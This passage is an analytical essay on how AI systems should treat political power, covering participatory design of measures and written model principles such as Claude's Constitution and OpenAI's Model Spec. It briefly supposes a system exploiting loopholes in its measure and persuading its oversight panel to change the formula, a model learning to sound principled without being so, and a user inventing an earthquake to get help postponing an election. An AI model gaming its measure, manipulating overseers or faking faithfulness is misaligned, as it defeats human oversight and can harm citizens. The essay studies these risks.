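Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, who study the measurement of well-being, argued in *Democratising Measurement* (2022) that experts shouldn't define thick concepts by themselves. A measure of well-being contains judgments about what makes a life go well, and training in statistics gives nobody special authority to make those judgments. They worked with staff at Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship, and with people who had experience of hardship, on an account of what thriving means for people in that position.

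The same approach would answer much of the objection about authority, because some of the people who live under a measure would have helped write it and could revise it later. It is harder to use for a whole country, where the participants include political enemies and most citizens will never attend. The usual solution is a random sample, but in a sample of 100 people, a minority that makes up 2 percent of the population has about a one in eight chance of having no members.

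Participation also does more to improve the choice of measure than to protect the measure from an optimizer. A panel that met every two years would probably discover a loophole long after the system had begun to exploit it. The panel would also become a target, because if its members relied on the system for information, the easiest way for the system to raise its score might be to persuade them to change the formula. A co-designed measure is safer when people use it to judge what a system has done than when the system optimizes for it, provided the system has no part in briefing those people.

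### Written principles

Some AI companies describe in ordinary language how a model should treat political power and leave the model to apply the description. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants its model Claude to have. It lists the rule of law, legitimate authority and political freedom among many values for Claude to weigh against one another, in no particular order and without numerical weights. Claude is meant to judge bids for power by whether the process is fair, whether checks such as elections and courts still apply, and whether people are acting openly. The document also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control of society, partly because such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, which AI could make unnecessary.

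OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec and opposes a future in which a few people control AI. A 2025 version of the spec rules out using OpenAI's models to manipulate people on a large scale or erode their participation in civic life.

Principles of this kind can distinguish cases that an indicator would confuse. One government might postpone an election by three weeks after an earthquake, with a new date and the opposition's consent, while another might postpone one indefinitely after a bad poll. An indicator that recorded only whether the vote took place on time would treat the two alike, but a model that applies principles of fairness and checks on power has grounds to help the first government and refuse the second.

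Anthropic also tells Claude not to use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people at once. A system that followed these rules could not raise public belief in a government's legitimacy by manipulation, even if someone rewarded it for doing so.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match the document. If training rewards answers that a grader considers faithful to the principles, the grader's score becomes a proxy for faithfulness, and a model could learn to sound scrupulous about power without being so. Users can also exploit the reliance on judgment. Anthropic notes that Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to, so an official planning to cancel an election could describe an earthquake that never happened. A country's officials make different mistakes, but the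 same model serves millions of people, so one mistaken idea of legitimacy could affect all of them.

Citizens have little power to contest any of this. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that the document gives directions to the model but gives users no assurances, and no way to object if it fails to protect them. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, warn that constitutional language may obscure who holds power over the model's behavior. National constitutions usually bind the people in charge, but the company can rewrite this one by itself. OpenAI is in a similar position. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that its new principles oppose the concentration of power in a few companies, but OpenAI is one of those companies and would have to enforce the principle against itself.

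The blogger thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is obviously too early to make the constitution harder to change, because it is an early draft on extremely hard questions and circumstances will change quickly. That is a good reason to keep it easy to amend, but it doesn't show that only Anthropic should be able to amend it. People who dislike Anthropic's idea of legitimate power can use another company's model, but they have no such choice when their government is the customer.
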